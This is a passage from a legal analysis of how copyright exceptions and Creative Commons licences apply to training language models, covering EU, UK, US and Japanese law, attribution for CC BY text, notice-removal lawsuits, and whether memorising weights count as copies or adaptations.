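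The licence's terms are a greater difficulty, because Article 4 requires an express reservation. An ND licence restricts only sharing, so it reserves nothing that private training copies need. An NC licence comes closer because it withholds permission for commercial copying, but withholding permission is different from expressly reserving a right. The 4.0 NC licences use the words "expressly reserves" only for the right to collect royalties. Version 3.0 has a broader sentence reserving all rights that the licence does not expressly grant, which gives owners of older NC text a slightly better argument.

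Section 2(a)(2) is the strongest reason to think that training does not need the licence's permission. It says the licence does not apply where a copyright exception covers the use, so it would be odd to read the same licence as disabling an exception. An owner could reply that the exception never covers reserved works, so section 2(a)(2) has no effect on them. But that assumes the licence is a reservation, which is the point in dispute. No ruling discussed here settles it, but the wording favours developers, even for NC text.

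Owners can reserve their rights separately from the licence. A site might publish articles under CC BY and use *robots.txt*, a file of instructions for crawlers, to tell AI crawlers to stay away. The reservation removes the Article 4 exception, but a developer can still copy the articles under CC BY by meeting its conditions. With an NC licence, the same reservation would leave a commercial developer with neither the exception nor a licence that covers its use.

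Only rights holders can make a reservation. Luth points out that Wikipedia's editors keep the copyright in what they write and do not transfer it to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, so it is unclear who could opt out for an article with hundreds of authors.

Uncertainty about which opt-outs are valid is also a practical burden. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out as a workable compromise but says it needs clear criteria and standard machine-readable reservations.

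### Why research teams chose the stricter exception

Universities and public research institutes can use Article 3, under which opt-outs have no effect, but many of those building open models follow Article 4 instead. To find out why, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) interviewed people from seven European projects for *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, a study involving the think tank Open Future. Two of the projects, Pleias and GPT-NL, avoid unlicensed text and so need no exception. The other five use copyrighted text from the web.

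Projects usually choose Article 4 over Article 3 because of how the model will be used after training. The consortium behind PLLUM, a family of Polish language models, is made up entirely of research institutions, but it chose Article 4 because it wanted businesses to be able to use the models. SOOFI, a German project that builds models for industry, began under Article 3 and moved to Article 4 because it doubted that Article 3 covers a model released for commercial use. One interviewee said that being a scientific institution was not enough, "because purpose matters".

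Other teams claim Article 3 but still follow the stricter rule and honour opt-outs. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, believes that Article 3 covers its training, yet it aims not to train on pages whose owners have opted out. Its EU funding requires results that companies can use. The climate-publications archive in the study also honours opt-outs, to protect its reputation and to avoid starting again if someone disputes its right to rely on Article 3. GAMS, a Slovenian project, is the clearest example of a team relying on Article 3.

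Teams that rely on Article 4 have to search for opt-outs in robots.txt files, terms of use and individual documents, and these can contradict one another. One interviewee said that filtering out every opt-out written in ordinary language would use a significant part of the project's computing budget. Article 4 also has no provision for keeping the text after mining to verify results.

These teams may be more cautious than the directive requires. Article 3 limits who may mine and for what purpose, but not what the public later does with the results. The directive denies research status to bodies that give a controlling company preferential access to their results, but an open release gives everyone the same access. Drabczyk and Tarkowski ask EU lawmakers to confirm that research bodies can publish weights under open terms without losing the Article 3 exception. Their sample shows how some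 teams reason, but it is small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common the choice is.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK has a narrower exception than the EU. Section 29A of its copyright act allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company training a commercial model in the UK therefore needs permission or some other defence. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception with an opt-out, which would require new legislation. The current rule matters less if developers train elsewhere. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images dropped its training claim in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK.

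Japan's rule is much broader. Article 30-4 of its copyright act lets anyone, including companies, use a work for data analysis as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings it expresses. The article has no opt-out, but it does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. The guidance also excludes training that aims to make a model reproduce particular works. Within those limits, a Japanese developer can train on NC or ND text without relying on its licence.

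### Can the licence still bind as a contract?

Bommarito and colleagues argue that developers have a reason to filter training data by licence even if fair use defeats a copyright claim. They treat a licence as a contract, so a developer who ignores its terms may still be liable for breach. They argue that developers who train on Wikipedia's text without following its attribution and ShareAlike terms are generally in breach.

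Their general point has support in US law. Federal copyright law overrides (*preempts*) state-law claims that only duplicate copyright, but courts disagree about when a contract claim does so. Bommarito and colleagues cite a survey of 279 cases in which the prevailing approach was to let contract claims stand. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), for example, a federal appeals court enforced a licence against a buyer who had put a database of telephone listings online, and it did not need to decide whether copyright protected the listings. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court held that copyright law overrode a lyrics website's terms against commercial copying.

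The argument is harder to make about a Creative Commons licence, because one of its own terms, Section 2(a)(2), makes the licence inapplicable to uses covered by a copyright exception. A developer whose training is fair use can therefore accept that the licence is a contract and still not be bound by its conditions. The licence also binds people who exercise the rights it grants, and a developer relying on fair use does not need those rights. Creative Commons, Luth, Spichtinger and Guadamuz all hold that the conditions do not apply where an exception does, and the wording of the 4.0 licences favours their view.

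Bommarito and colleagues have a stronger argument about website terms of service, which often forbid scraping or AI training and may apply even where a copyright exception allows the copying. If the historian had posted the canal article on a blogging platform whose terms ban automated downloads, the CC BY-SA licence would cover the historian's copyright but would not cancel the platform's terms. KL3M's check of website terms would catch the conflict, but a filter that looks only for a Creative Commons label would miss it.

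The EU directive makes contract terms that conflict with the exception in Article 3 unenforceable, but it does not protect the exception in Article 4 in this way. A commercial developer could therefore face a contract claim over website terms that a university could ignore.

### What a licence filter adds

A licence filter directs developers to text whose owners have apparently offered it for reuse. This helps them get text from a lawful source, which matters even when training itself is lawful. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement concerned the source of its books, and both EU exceptions depend on lawful access. The filter doesn't help when the label is wrong, for example if someone uploads a pirated book and marks it CC BY.

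A licence can also let developers publish the corpus, which the EU exceptions do not cover. Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe HPLT, a European project that spent €6 million turning web crawls into 50 terabytes of clean text in 200 languages. The project is uncertain whether it can legally share the result, so other researchers may have to repeat the work. Kandpal and colleagues could publish the Common Pile because they chose text whose licences allow redistribution. When a corpus is public, outsiders can inspect it or check a model's output for passages memorised from it.

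Using licensed text also makes a developer less dependent on any one court or legislature. The 4.0 licences grant permissions worldwide and irrevocably, whereas fair use is a defence under US law and Article 4 applies only under EU law. Pleias describes its reliance on open data as "regulatory hedging" because it expects the law to change. A developer who relies on the licence also doesn't need to look for opt-outs from the TDM exception, although the AI Act still requires a copyright policy.

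A licence filter matters most if a court decides that no exception covers training, because the licence's conditions would then apply in full. A developer with a corpus of CC BY articles could legally copy them all, but would have to give credit when sharing the text. KL3M's strict rule on CC BY makes most sense in that situation.

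## Why are public-domain text, CC0 and CC BY accepted first?

A developer whose corpus is entirely in the public domain would have nothing to change if a court decided that no copyright exception covers training. Nobody holds a copyright in the text, so downloading it, training on it and releasing the weights cannot infringe one, and a chatbot may repeat a whole page. CC0 has the same effect, provided that the person who applied it owned the rights. CC BY leaves the copyright in place but allows commercial use and adaptations, so a commercial developer only has to give credit. It is hard, though, to decide what counts as credit for a trained model and to find out whose text an answer repeats.

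### Text that copyright never protected

Bommarito and colleagues put each possible source for KL3M through three tests in turn. The first is whether the text was free of copyright from the start, and two US rules settle most cases. Under section 105 of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 105), copyright does not protect works that federal officers and employees write as part of their jobs, with a few exceptions such as some academic writing by teachers at military academies. The *government edicts doctrine*, which US courts trace back to *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), keeps the law free to copy, including statutes, court decisions, administrative rulings and public ordinances. Unlike section 105, it also covers the states. The Supreme Court confirmed the doctrine in 2020 in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*.

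Some material on government websites is not in the public domain. An outside contractor who writes a report for a federal agency may hold copyright in it. A state agency may also hold copyright in a tourist brochure it publishes, because the agency is not federal and the brochure is not law.

Public-domain documents can also contain copyrighted passages. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of a federal publication that quotes a book still in copyright, and they accept that some of this material may remain in the Common Pile. Anyone may copy the court decisions on Westlaw, but Ross infringed copyright by copying the headnotes that Westlaw's editors had added to them.

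Section 105 applies only to protection "under this title", meaning US law, so it does not settle whether a federal report is free to copy in Germany or Japan. Many other governments keep copyright in their own documents and license them instead. The UK has Crown copyright, and the European Commission allows reuse by anyone who acknowledges the source, under Decision 2011/833/EU. KL3M's last test, which is whether a licence gives enough freedom, therefore applies to both UK and Commission documents.

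Bommarito and colleagues object to the UK's Open Government Licence but include legislation published under it in KL3M. They criticise it together with the Open Justice Licence, which covers court judgments and requires separate permission for computational analysis. That restriction most likely applies only to the Open Justice Licence. The Open Government Licence allows commercial use and adaptation in return for an acknowledgement. If so, they were right to include the legislation, and their criticism should not deter other developers from using text under the Open Government Licence. The choice hardly affects KL3M, since UK legislation supplies about 2 billion of its estimated 1,348 billion tokens.

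Most of KL3M depends on a less explicit permission than a CC BY licence. By the project's own estimates, company filings with the US securities regulator supply about 72 per cent of its tokens, while its 12 copyright-free datasets supply only about 24 per cent. Companies and their lawyers write these filings and can hold copyright in them. Bommarito and colleagues accept them because securities law requires companies to disclose the information, and because they believe this law and the filing system's terms give the public sufficient rights. That view is reasonable, but it infers permission from disclosure rules. KL3M leaves out most scientific papers published under CC BY, which grants the rights expressly.

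### Text that entered the public domain

KL3M's next test is whether a work has lost its copyright. The most common reason is age. KL3M includes the second edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, from 1910, because recent editions are still under copyright.

Copyright in the same work can expire at different times in different countries. In the United States, copyright in older books generally lasts 95 years from publication, so another year's books become free each January. Kandpal and colleagues collected their corpus in late 2024 and took books published before 1929. In 2026 the equivalent cut-off is 1931. In the EU and the UK, copyright generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) has been free to copy in the United States since 2022, but Christie died in 1976, so British copyright lasts until the end of 2046. George Orwell's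 *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) has been free in Britain since 2021 but is protected in the United States until the end of 2044. A developer in Paris therefore cannot assume that every old book in a US corpus is free in France.

Developers often accept texts above a set age, because finding out when each author died would take too long. For the digitised part of the GPT-NL corpus, Van Oort and colleagues took only archive documents that were at least 100 years old, and often several decades older. That removes most of the risk, but a Dutch text from 1926 is still protected if its author lived until 1956 or later. The Dutch text in Common Corpus is safer because it is mostly about 140 years old, but a model trained on it learns mainly nineteenth-century Dutch.

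Kandpal and colleagues write in their announcement of the Common Pile that the public domain is a legal status, not a licence, and that there is often no definitive evidence that a document has it. They found the Public Domain Mark on only a minority of works. More often, a library states the public-domain status for a whole collection or in the small print of its website. Developers who use public-domain text therefore depend heavily on librarians' judgement about its legal status.

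Two of KL3M's other routes into the public domain are less certain than copyright expiry. The first covers its roughly 6.6 million patent documents. The US patent office describes the text and drawings of patents as "typically not subject to copyright restrictions", but there are exceptions. The federal rule that KL3M cites, 37 CFR 1.71, lets an applicant claim copyright in part of a patent, such as a program listing, as long as everyone may make facsimile copies of the document. Most patents carry no such claim, but a careful developer could search for those that do.

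The other uncertain route is the Federal Depository Library Program, which sends government publications to libraries across the United States. Bommarito and colleagues argue that a protected work may enter the public domain through inclusion in the programme. They cite a statute requiring the libraries to make government publications available for the public's "free use". But the words they quote contain no mention of copyright, and a library can lend a novel for free without ending the novelist's copyright. The argument matters only for the programme's non-federal works. The loggers' handbook of 1951 came to KL3M through this programme, but it is a federal document, so section 105 already covers it.

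### CC0 and the person who applied it

KL3M always accepts CC0 text, on the ground that it poses no copyright or contract risk. This is true when a text's author chose CC0, but less clear for one of KL3M's sources, the RECAP archive of US federal court documents. KL3M's legal basis for using RECAP is section 105 together with a CC0 dedication by the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs the archive.

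Section 105 covers the judges' orders in the archive. But court files also contain complaints and briefs that private lawyers wrote, and neither section 105 nor the Free Law Project's waiver removes the lawyers' copyright. RECAP supplies about 71 billion tokens, or 5 per cent of KL3M. A lawsuit over training on old briefs seems unlikely, and a developer might well have a good fair use defence, but KL3M's rule is meant to make that kind of defence unnecessary.

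### Terms attached to scans and downloads

Once a text passes either public-domain test, Bommarito and colleagues generally stop checking. They reason that most contractual restrictions have no legal basis where no copyright exists. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning about contract claims, which the *ProCD* ruling on telephone listings supports.

Terms attached to public-domain text matter most for scanned books. Scanning a page does not normally create a new copyright in its words, but whoever hosts the scan can put terms on the download. Google, for example, puts a notice at the front of its scans of out-of-copyright books asking people to use the files for non-commercial purposes. A request like this is probably not a contract. A site that makes users accept such terms before they download has a stronger claim, though only against those who accepted them. If a library offers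 the same scan without conditions, a developer can avoid the question by using that copy.

### What CC BY requires as credit

Anyone who shares a CC BY 4.0 text must credit the owner, keep the notices, link to the original and note any changes. They must also keep the owner's disclaimer of warranties and include the licence or a link to it. They need to pass on only the names and notices that the owner supplied, and must remove the credit as far as practicable if the owner asks.

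Section 3(a)(2) of the licence allows a user to meet the attribution requirements "in any reasonable manner based on the medium, means, and context" of the sharing, such as by linking to a page that holds the required information. This makes credit possible at a large scale, because one link can lead to many names. The word "reasonable" also leaves room for dispute, because courts would have to decide what it means for a language model.

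Version 3.0, which covers some older papers, also requires the title of the work if the owner supplied one. It ends the licence automatically after a breach and, unlike version 4.0, gives no 30-day chance to fix the mistake. A developer with papers under several versions can meet the strictest wording for all of them by recording the title, authors, link, licence version and changes.

### Three standards for credit

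Creative Commons, the Wikimedia Foundation and the KL3M team apply different standards for attribution, and Creative Commons has the least demanding one. It says that attribution for training "could be a simple link" to the source of the dataset. Where a product can connect an answer to a particular work, for instance because it retrieved a web page for that answer, a credit with the answer is "ideal". This is its advice to cautious developers, so Creative Commons, which wrote the licences, considers a link acceptable even for them. But under the licence's own example, the link has to lead to the creators' names, so a dataset page that lists only "scientific papers, various authors" would not be enough.

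KL3M's builders sent the Wikimedia Foundation a legal inquiry and quote part of its reply. The foundation wrote that "a *general* notice to customers" would not be an adequate solution, and that AI developers must follow the attribution and ShareAlike conditions. It added that many language model companies may be breaking the letter or the spirit of the licences. The reply concerned Wikipedia, which is licensed under CC BY-SA, but CC BY has the same attribution condition.

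Bommarito and colleagues read the letter as rejecting general notices, and conclude that a developer might have to credit the particular works behind each output. The quoted words also support a narrower reading, in which the foundation objects to who sees the notice. Its stated reason is that the notice must reach "everyone the content is shared with, not just customers". A public list of sources that anyone using the model can open would answer that objection. The foundation also can't decide the matter for Wikipedia's authors, who hold the copyright.

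In November 2025 the foundation asked for more than a notice, urging AI developers to credit Wikipedia's contributors when their products use its information in answers, according to PYMNTS's *Wikipedia Urges AI Companies to Stop Website Scraping*. The request was about transparency and respect for editors' work, and it covers information, which copyright doesn't protect. Others who share their work freely have similar wishes. Creative Commons' *CC at Wikimania 2026* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop it held that year named the lack of attribution and provenance in AI outputs as one of the two most pressing problems. Developers who comply with the licence may therefore still disappoint many of the people who chose it.

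KL3M has the strictest standard, and EU documents meet it because one acknowledgement covers 1.4 million of them. KL3M's builders think a general notice for a dataset or model is simple to provide, but that crediting the specific work behind a specific output is difficult and expensive, and perhaps impossible. So their reason for refusing most CC BY text applies only to what the model writes, not to a corpus or a file of weights.

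### A corpus of one million CC BY papers

Suppose a developer collects one million scientific papers under CC BY, with five authors each on average. A credit record for one paper, with the names, title, link, licence version and a note of changes, takes perhaps 300 bytes, so the records for all the papers total about 300 megabytes. If each paper has 40 kilobytes of text, the papers total 40 gigabytes, and the credits add less than 1 per cent.

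If the developer releases the papers as a *published dataset*, it shares the text itself, so the attribution condition clearly applies. It can put the credit in the same row of the file as the paper. KL3M's files suit this because they have fields for each document's source, licence and identifier. Kandpal and colleagues also consider attribution relatively straightforward when a developer redistributes data. The main danger is that cleaning software strips headers and footers, where many papers carry their authors' names and licence notices, so a developer that looks for the credits only after cleaning may already have deleted them.

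The CC BY licence on the KL3M and GPT-NL corpora applies to each collection as a whole. It does not replace the credits for individual documents or add an attribution condition to the public-domain ones.

It is uncertain whether a developer shares the papers at all by distributing *released weights*. If the weights are neither a copy nor an adaptation of a paper, CC BY requires nothing when the developer releases them. If a court decided otherwise, the developer could still give credit. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes in a common format, so including the 300 megabytes of credits would add about 2 per cent to the download. The developer could also link to the credits instead. That would meet Creative Commons' standard, and probably the Wikimedia Foundation's too if the link were public. It would not meet KL3M's if that standard required telling users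 which paper lay behind each answer.

Giving credit is harder in a *chatbot answer*. The licence requires no credit for a fact from one of the papers, such as the melting point of an alloy. But if the chatbot repeats a paragraph of a paper's discussion, the developer has probably shared part of the paper and must credit its five authors, unless a copyright exception covers the passage. A link to a list of a million papers would be weak credit, because the reader could not tell which paper the paragraph came from. If the chatbot retrieved the paper to answer the question, the product already has the link and can show it.

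The developer can reduce the problem by training and filtering the model so that it rarely repeats long passages, or by looking for the source when it does.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Finding the source of a model's answer can mean searching the training corpus for the words in the answer, or estimating which documents influenced the model by working out how the answer would have changed without them. Thousands of papers may influence an answer without sharing a sentence with it.

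Complying with CC BY requires only searching a model's output for words repeated from its training data, because the attribution condition applies to sharing an author's expression. An author whose paper helped a model learn how chemists write has no claim to credit under the licence when the model writes its own sentence about chemistry. Much of the pessimism about attribution concerns tracing a model's predictions to the training data that influenced them, which Kandpal and colleagues described in June 2025 as still an active area of research.

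Searching for exact words is practical if the developer has kept its corpus. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, released OLMoTrace, which does this for its OLMo models. It searches trillions of tokens of training text and, within seconds, shows documents that contain the same phrases as an answer. GitHub has offered a similar check since 2023, comparing suggestions from its coding assistant Copilot with public code on GitHub and listing the matching projects and their licences.

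These tools solve only part of the problem. Bommarito and colleagues point out that matching sequences of words needs costly infrastructure and will produce false matches and miss real ones. A stock phrase such as "further research is needed" appears in countless papers and needs no credit, so the developer has to set a minimum length for matches. A close paraphrase or translation can still copy an author's expression, but an exact search will miss it. The same passage may also appear in several documents. For example, a paper on arXiv may share sentences with its abstract, which is under CC0, so anyone may repeat those sentences from the abstract without credit.

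Exact matching weakens KL3M's objection to CC BY for long verbatim passages, the clearest cases of copying. The objection is stronger for paraphrases. A developer who hosts a model can check each answer before showing it, but one who releases the weights cannot make others run the check.

### Lawsuits over removed notices

US law also protects the notices themselves. Section 1202(b) of the copyright act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids anyone to intentionally remove *copyright management information* without the authority of the owner or the law. This information includes the title, the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms of use. The ban applies only if the person knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will enable or conceal an infringement. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation.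 If a court treated each of the million papers as a violation, the minimum would be $2.5 billion.

Authors have brought this claim against AI developers in two forms, one alleging that the model leaves out the notice when it reproduces a text, and the other that the developer strips the notice while preparing the text for training.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, rejected the claim about outputs on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and a related tool, Codex. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, many of which require attribution, and alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced it nearly word for word without the required notices. Writing for the court, Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury.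 But he held that the tools create new works that never contained the notices, rather than removing notices from a copy of an existing work.

The court did not rule on removal during training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the court's refusal to stretch a narrow provision. The subtitle of *Doe v. Github* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, credits the court with saving AI training, which overstates a ruling about outputs. Both organisations had filed briefs in the case. CCIA itself notes that close similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

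Music publishers are pressing a similar claim against Anthropic. The day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it to support its request to dismiss the claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The judge set a hearing for 21 October.

The claim about training has done better in New York. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed such a claim to go forward in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* in December 2025. On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, revived a lawsuit that a judge had dismissed in 2024. In that lawsuit, the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet allege that OpenAI stripped authors' names, titles and other details from thousands of articles before training ChatGPT on them.

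The Second Circuit decided only that the publishers may sue. Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, reports that two of the three judges found a sufficient injury because OpenAI allegedly made unauthorised copies of the articles when removing the details. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the details in place. The majority did not decide whether removing the details is an injury in itself. Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own case, notes that the publishers may now amend their complaint and that the court has not ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

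The New York ruling would be less useful to a CC BY paper's author than to a news publisher. The majority relied on unauthorised copying, but CC BY lets anyone copy the paper and requires credit only when they share it. A developer that strips the authors' names from a private training copy has not yet infringed anything, so there may be no infringement for the removal to conceal. That changes if the developer publishes the stripped papers, or if it should have known that its model would repeat them without credit. Saving the names and notices in a separate record before cleaning the text takes little effort and makes intentional removal much harder to prove.

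The programmers' lawsuit against GitHub also includes two claims for breach of contract, which were not part of the appeal. These claims could test the contract argument of Bommarito and colleagues. A win for the programmers would not settle the question for CC BY 4.0, because common software licences such as the MIT licence have no equivalent of its Section 2(a)(2). Under that clause, the licence terms do not apply to uses covered by a copyright exception.

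## Is a trained model an adaptation, and what does that mean for NoDerivatives text?

Whether a model's weights are an adaptation of its training text matters little for CC BY papers, because a developer who releases the model has to provide at most a file of credits either way. It matters far more for text under a NoDerivatives (ND) or ShareAlike (SA) licence. If the weights are an adaptation of an ND essay, the developer may not release them. If they are an adaptation of an SA article, the developer may release them only under the same or a compatible licence. If they are not an adaptation, neither condition restricts the release.

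A model's weights might also be a copy of the training text, which is different from an adaptation. A photocopy of an essay reproduces the author's words, while a translation is a new work based on them. An ND licence permits sharing the photocopy but not the translation. Much of the evidence about trained models suggests that they contain copies of some texts, and developers who exclude ND text often treat this as evidence of adaptation.

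### The case for calling the weights an adaptation

GPT-NL's builders, Van Oort and colleagues, think a language model could be a derivative work, the usual American term for an adaptation. They reason that training arguably transforms or translates the text into the model by changing its weights, and that studies show models memorise parts of their training text. They describe the law as unresolved and take the cautious approach because they assume that the owners of much of the text in this grey area did not intend it for training.

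Their first reason, that a model depends on its training text, is too broad. A table of how often each word follows another in a novel also depends on the novel's text, but it contains none of the author's storytelling, and copyright does not give the author control over it. Memorisation is a better reason to call a model an adaptation, because a model that can repeat a page has kept the author's expression and not only facts about the text.

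The U.S. Copyright Office took this view in its 2025 report on training, concluding that weights raise a copyright issue when the model has retained substantial protected expression from a given work. A single model could then contain a copy of a famous poem and nothing protected from an obscure essay, so a court would have to examine the works one at a time. GPT-NL, by contrast, starts from the position that the model is a derivative of the whole corpus.

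### The case against

Under the 4.0 definition, a model is Adapted Material only if copyright or similar rights protect it and it modifies the licensed work in a way that requires the owner's permission.

It is unclear whether weights pass the first test. Copyright generally protects human creative choices, but a training program, not a person, sets the billions of numbers in a model. On the other hand, the licences treat the EU's database right as similar to copyright, and it protects investment rather than creativity. Developers who claim copyright in their weights, for example by releasing them under a copyright licence, also can't easily argue that the weights are unprotected.

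Guadamuz argues on his blog, TechnoLlama, that extracting information from a work is not one of the owner's exclusive rights, so training a model does not create a derivative of it. He also rejects the idea that everything a model generates is a derivative of everything in its training data. A poem generated by a chatbot, for example, is not an adaptation of his blog merely because the blog was in the training data.

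In November 2023, early in *Kadrey v. Meta*, US Judge Chhabria reached a similar conclusion when he dismissed the authors' claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing derivative works. He called the theory "nonsensical" because he saw no way to understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books. The authors had not shown that the models retained their text, so the ruling does not settle whether a model that has memorised a book is an adaptation of it.

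In *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) found significant problems with using "adapted material" to attach licence conditions to trained models. The licences' concept of technical modification, which covers changes of format, raised similar problems. They argue that a condition can bind a developer only where training or use involves an act that copyright controls.

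The argument that a trained model is not an adaptation is stronger for the model as a whole. Nobody could recognise the canal article by reading the weights, and a model trained without it would behave almost identically. The argument is weaker for texts the model can recite, so the number of such texts matters.

### How much training text can models reproduce?

Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave open-weight models the first 50 tokens of 100-token passages from books and calculated the probability that each model would produce the other 50 exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of doing so for passages that made up 42 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book. The figure was 0.13 per cent for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard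 Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta.

Hosted models can also reproduce books, even though their developers add filters. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported trying to extract the same *Harry Potter* book from four commercial models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77 per cent of it nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 about 70 per cent, without the researchers bypassing either model's safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96 per cent after they bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 per cent.

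These results don't mean that models store most of their training text. Jakub Wyczik, writing on the intellectual property blog IPKat, cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues (2025) that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters, like those trained on the Common Pile, could hold about 3 gigabytes. A trillion tokens of training text take up about 4 terabytes, so the model could store less than a thousandth of it. But it could still store many particular works, since 3 gigabytes is enough for about 6,000 novels of half a megabyte each.

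Models memorise a text more readily when it appears many times in the corpus, and larger models memorise more. A bestselling novel, popular song or standard legal notice is therefore more likely to be memorised than a typical journal article under an ND licence, which may appear only on the journal's site and in an archive or two. The risk is higher for an ND text that many websites have reposted unchanged, as the licence allows. Removing duplicates before training reduces the risk.

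### The Munich rulings

A German court has treated text memorised in a model's weights as a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and on 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

The court inferred from the models' output that their parameters contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced. According to the headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a judge can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. PwC's *LG München* reports the court's reasoning that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. German law counts a work as reproduced if it has a physical form through which people can perceive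 it, even indirectly. This applied even though the model stored the lyrics only as probability values.

In GEMA v. OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the text and data mining exception covers reproduction during the creation of training material, but not memorisation in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

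Förster (2026), a German law professor, reports some agreement among legal scholars with the judgment's finding that the model contains a reproduction. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court relied on small fragments, such as a 25-word chorus. He argues that a model's ability to reproduce a work doesn't show that it stores the work in a legally relevant sense, because memorisation arises from many parameters that also support its general language ability.

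The objection about fragments is good, because a short chorus is weak evidence about the rest of a song. The objection about how the model stores text is less convincing, because a compressed file also spreads a text across numbers that mean nothing individually. The file is still a copy if a computer can recover the text.

The same court made a similar comparison on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against Suno, an American company with an online music generator. The case concerned six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court held that training without a licence infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article from a journalists'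 union branch, reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still contain the picture or the song.

The Suno ruling extends the approach from lyrics to music, but it comes from the same regional court, so it is not independent support. Both judgments describe memorised works as reproductions. GPT-NL's rule assumes that a model is an adaptation of everything in its corpus, but that is not the main finding of either judgment.

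### The London ruling

The High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), a week before the first Munich judgment. Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for download. Under UK law, an article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

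Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She accepted that training on Getty's images altered the model's weights, but held that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). In her view, an article that has never contained a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy.

The Freelance describes the Munich court's Suno ruling as directly contradicting the London judgment. The courts' reasoning differs, but so did the facts before them. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the parties agreed that the images were not within the weights when the model entered the UK. In Munich, GEMA disputed that point and had outputs that matched its lyrics. The London judgment therefore gives little guidance on a language model that can reproduce an article, although it helps developers whose models can't.

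According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the Court of Appeal must decide whether a model trained abroad without permission can be an infringing copy. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because no UK court had considered the question before. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

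If Getty succeeded, the result would affect unlicensed text more than ND text, because Getty's theory depends on training having involved unlawful copying. BY-ND 4.0 lets a developer make private copies of a paper, including for commercial purposes, so training on BY-ND papers may involve no unlawful copying.

The EU's highest court may not resolve the disagreement soon. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, called it reasonable to argue that a model may be a copy, but predicted that the judges would avoid the question in the Like Company case. Advocate General Szpunar's advice to reject the training questions in that case makes this outcome more likely.

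### Why a memorised copy need not breach an ND licence

Suppose the Munich approach prevails, and a released model contains two pages of a paper under CC BY-ND 4.0. The developer has then shared a copy of part of the paper. The licence expressly allows this in section 2(a)(1), which lets users "reproduce and Share the Licensed Material, in whole or in part". As with a memorised passage from a CC BY paper, the developer must credit the authors and must not add terms that restrict what recipients may do with those pages.

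If weights are a format like MP3, as the Munich court's comparison suggests, storing a text in them looks like a change of format, which never produces Adapted Material. A developer shouldn't rely too heavily on this argument, because an MP3 file holds one song for playback, whereas a model mixes traces of millions of texts to produce new ones. Szkalej and Senftleben also regard the concept of technical modification as problematic here.

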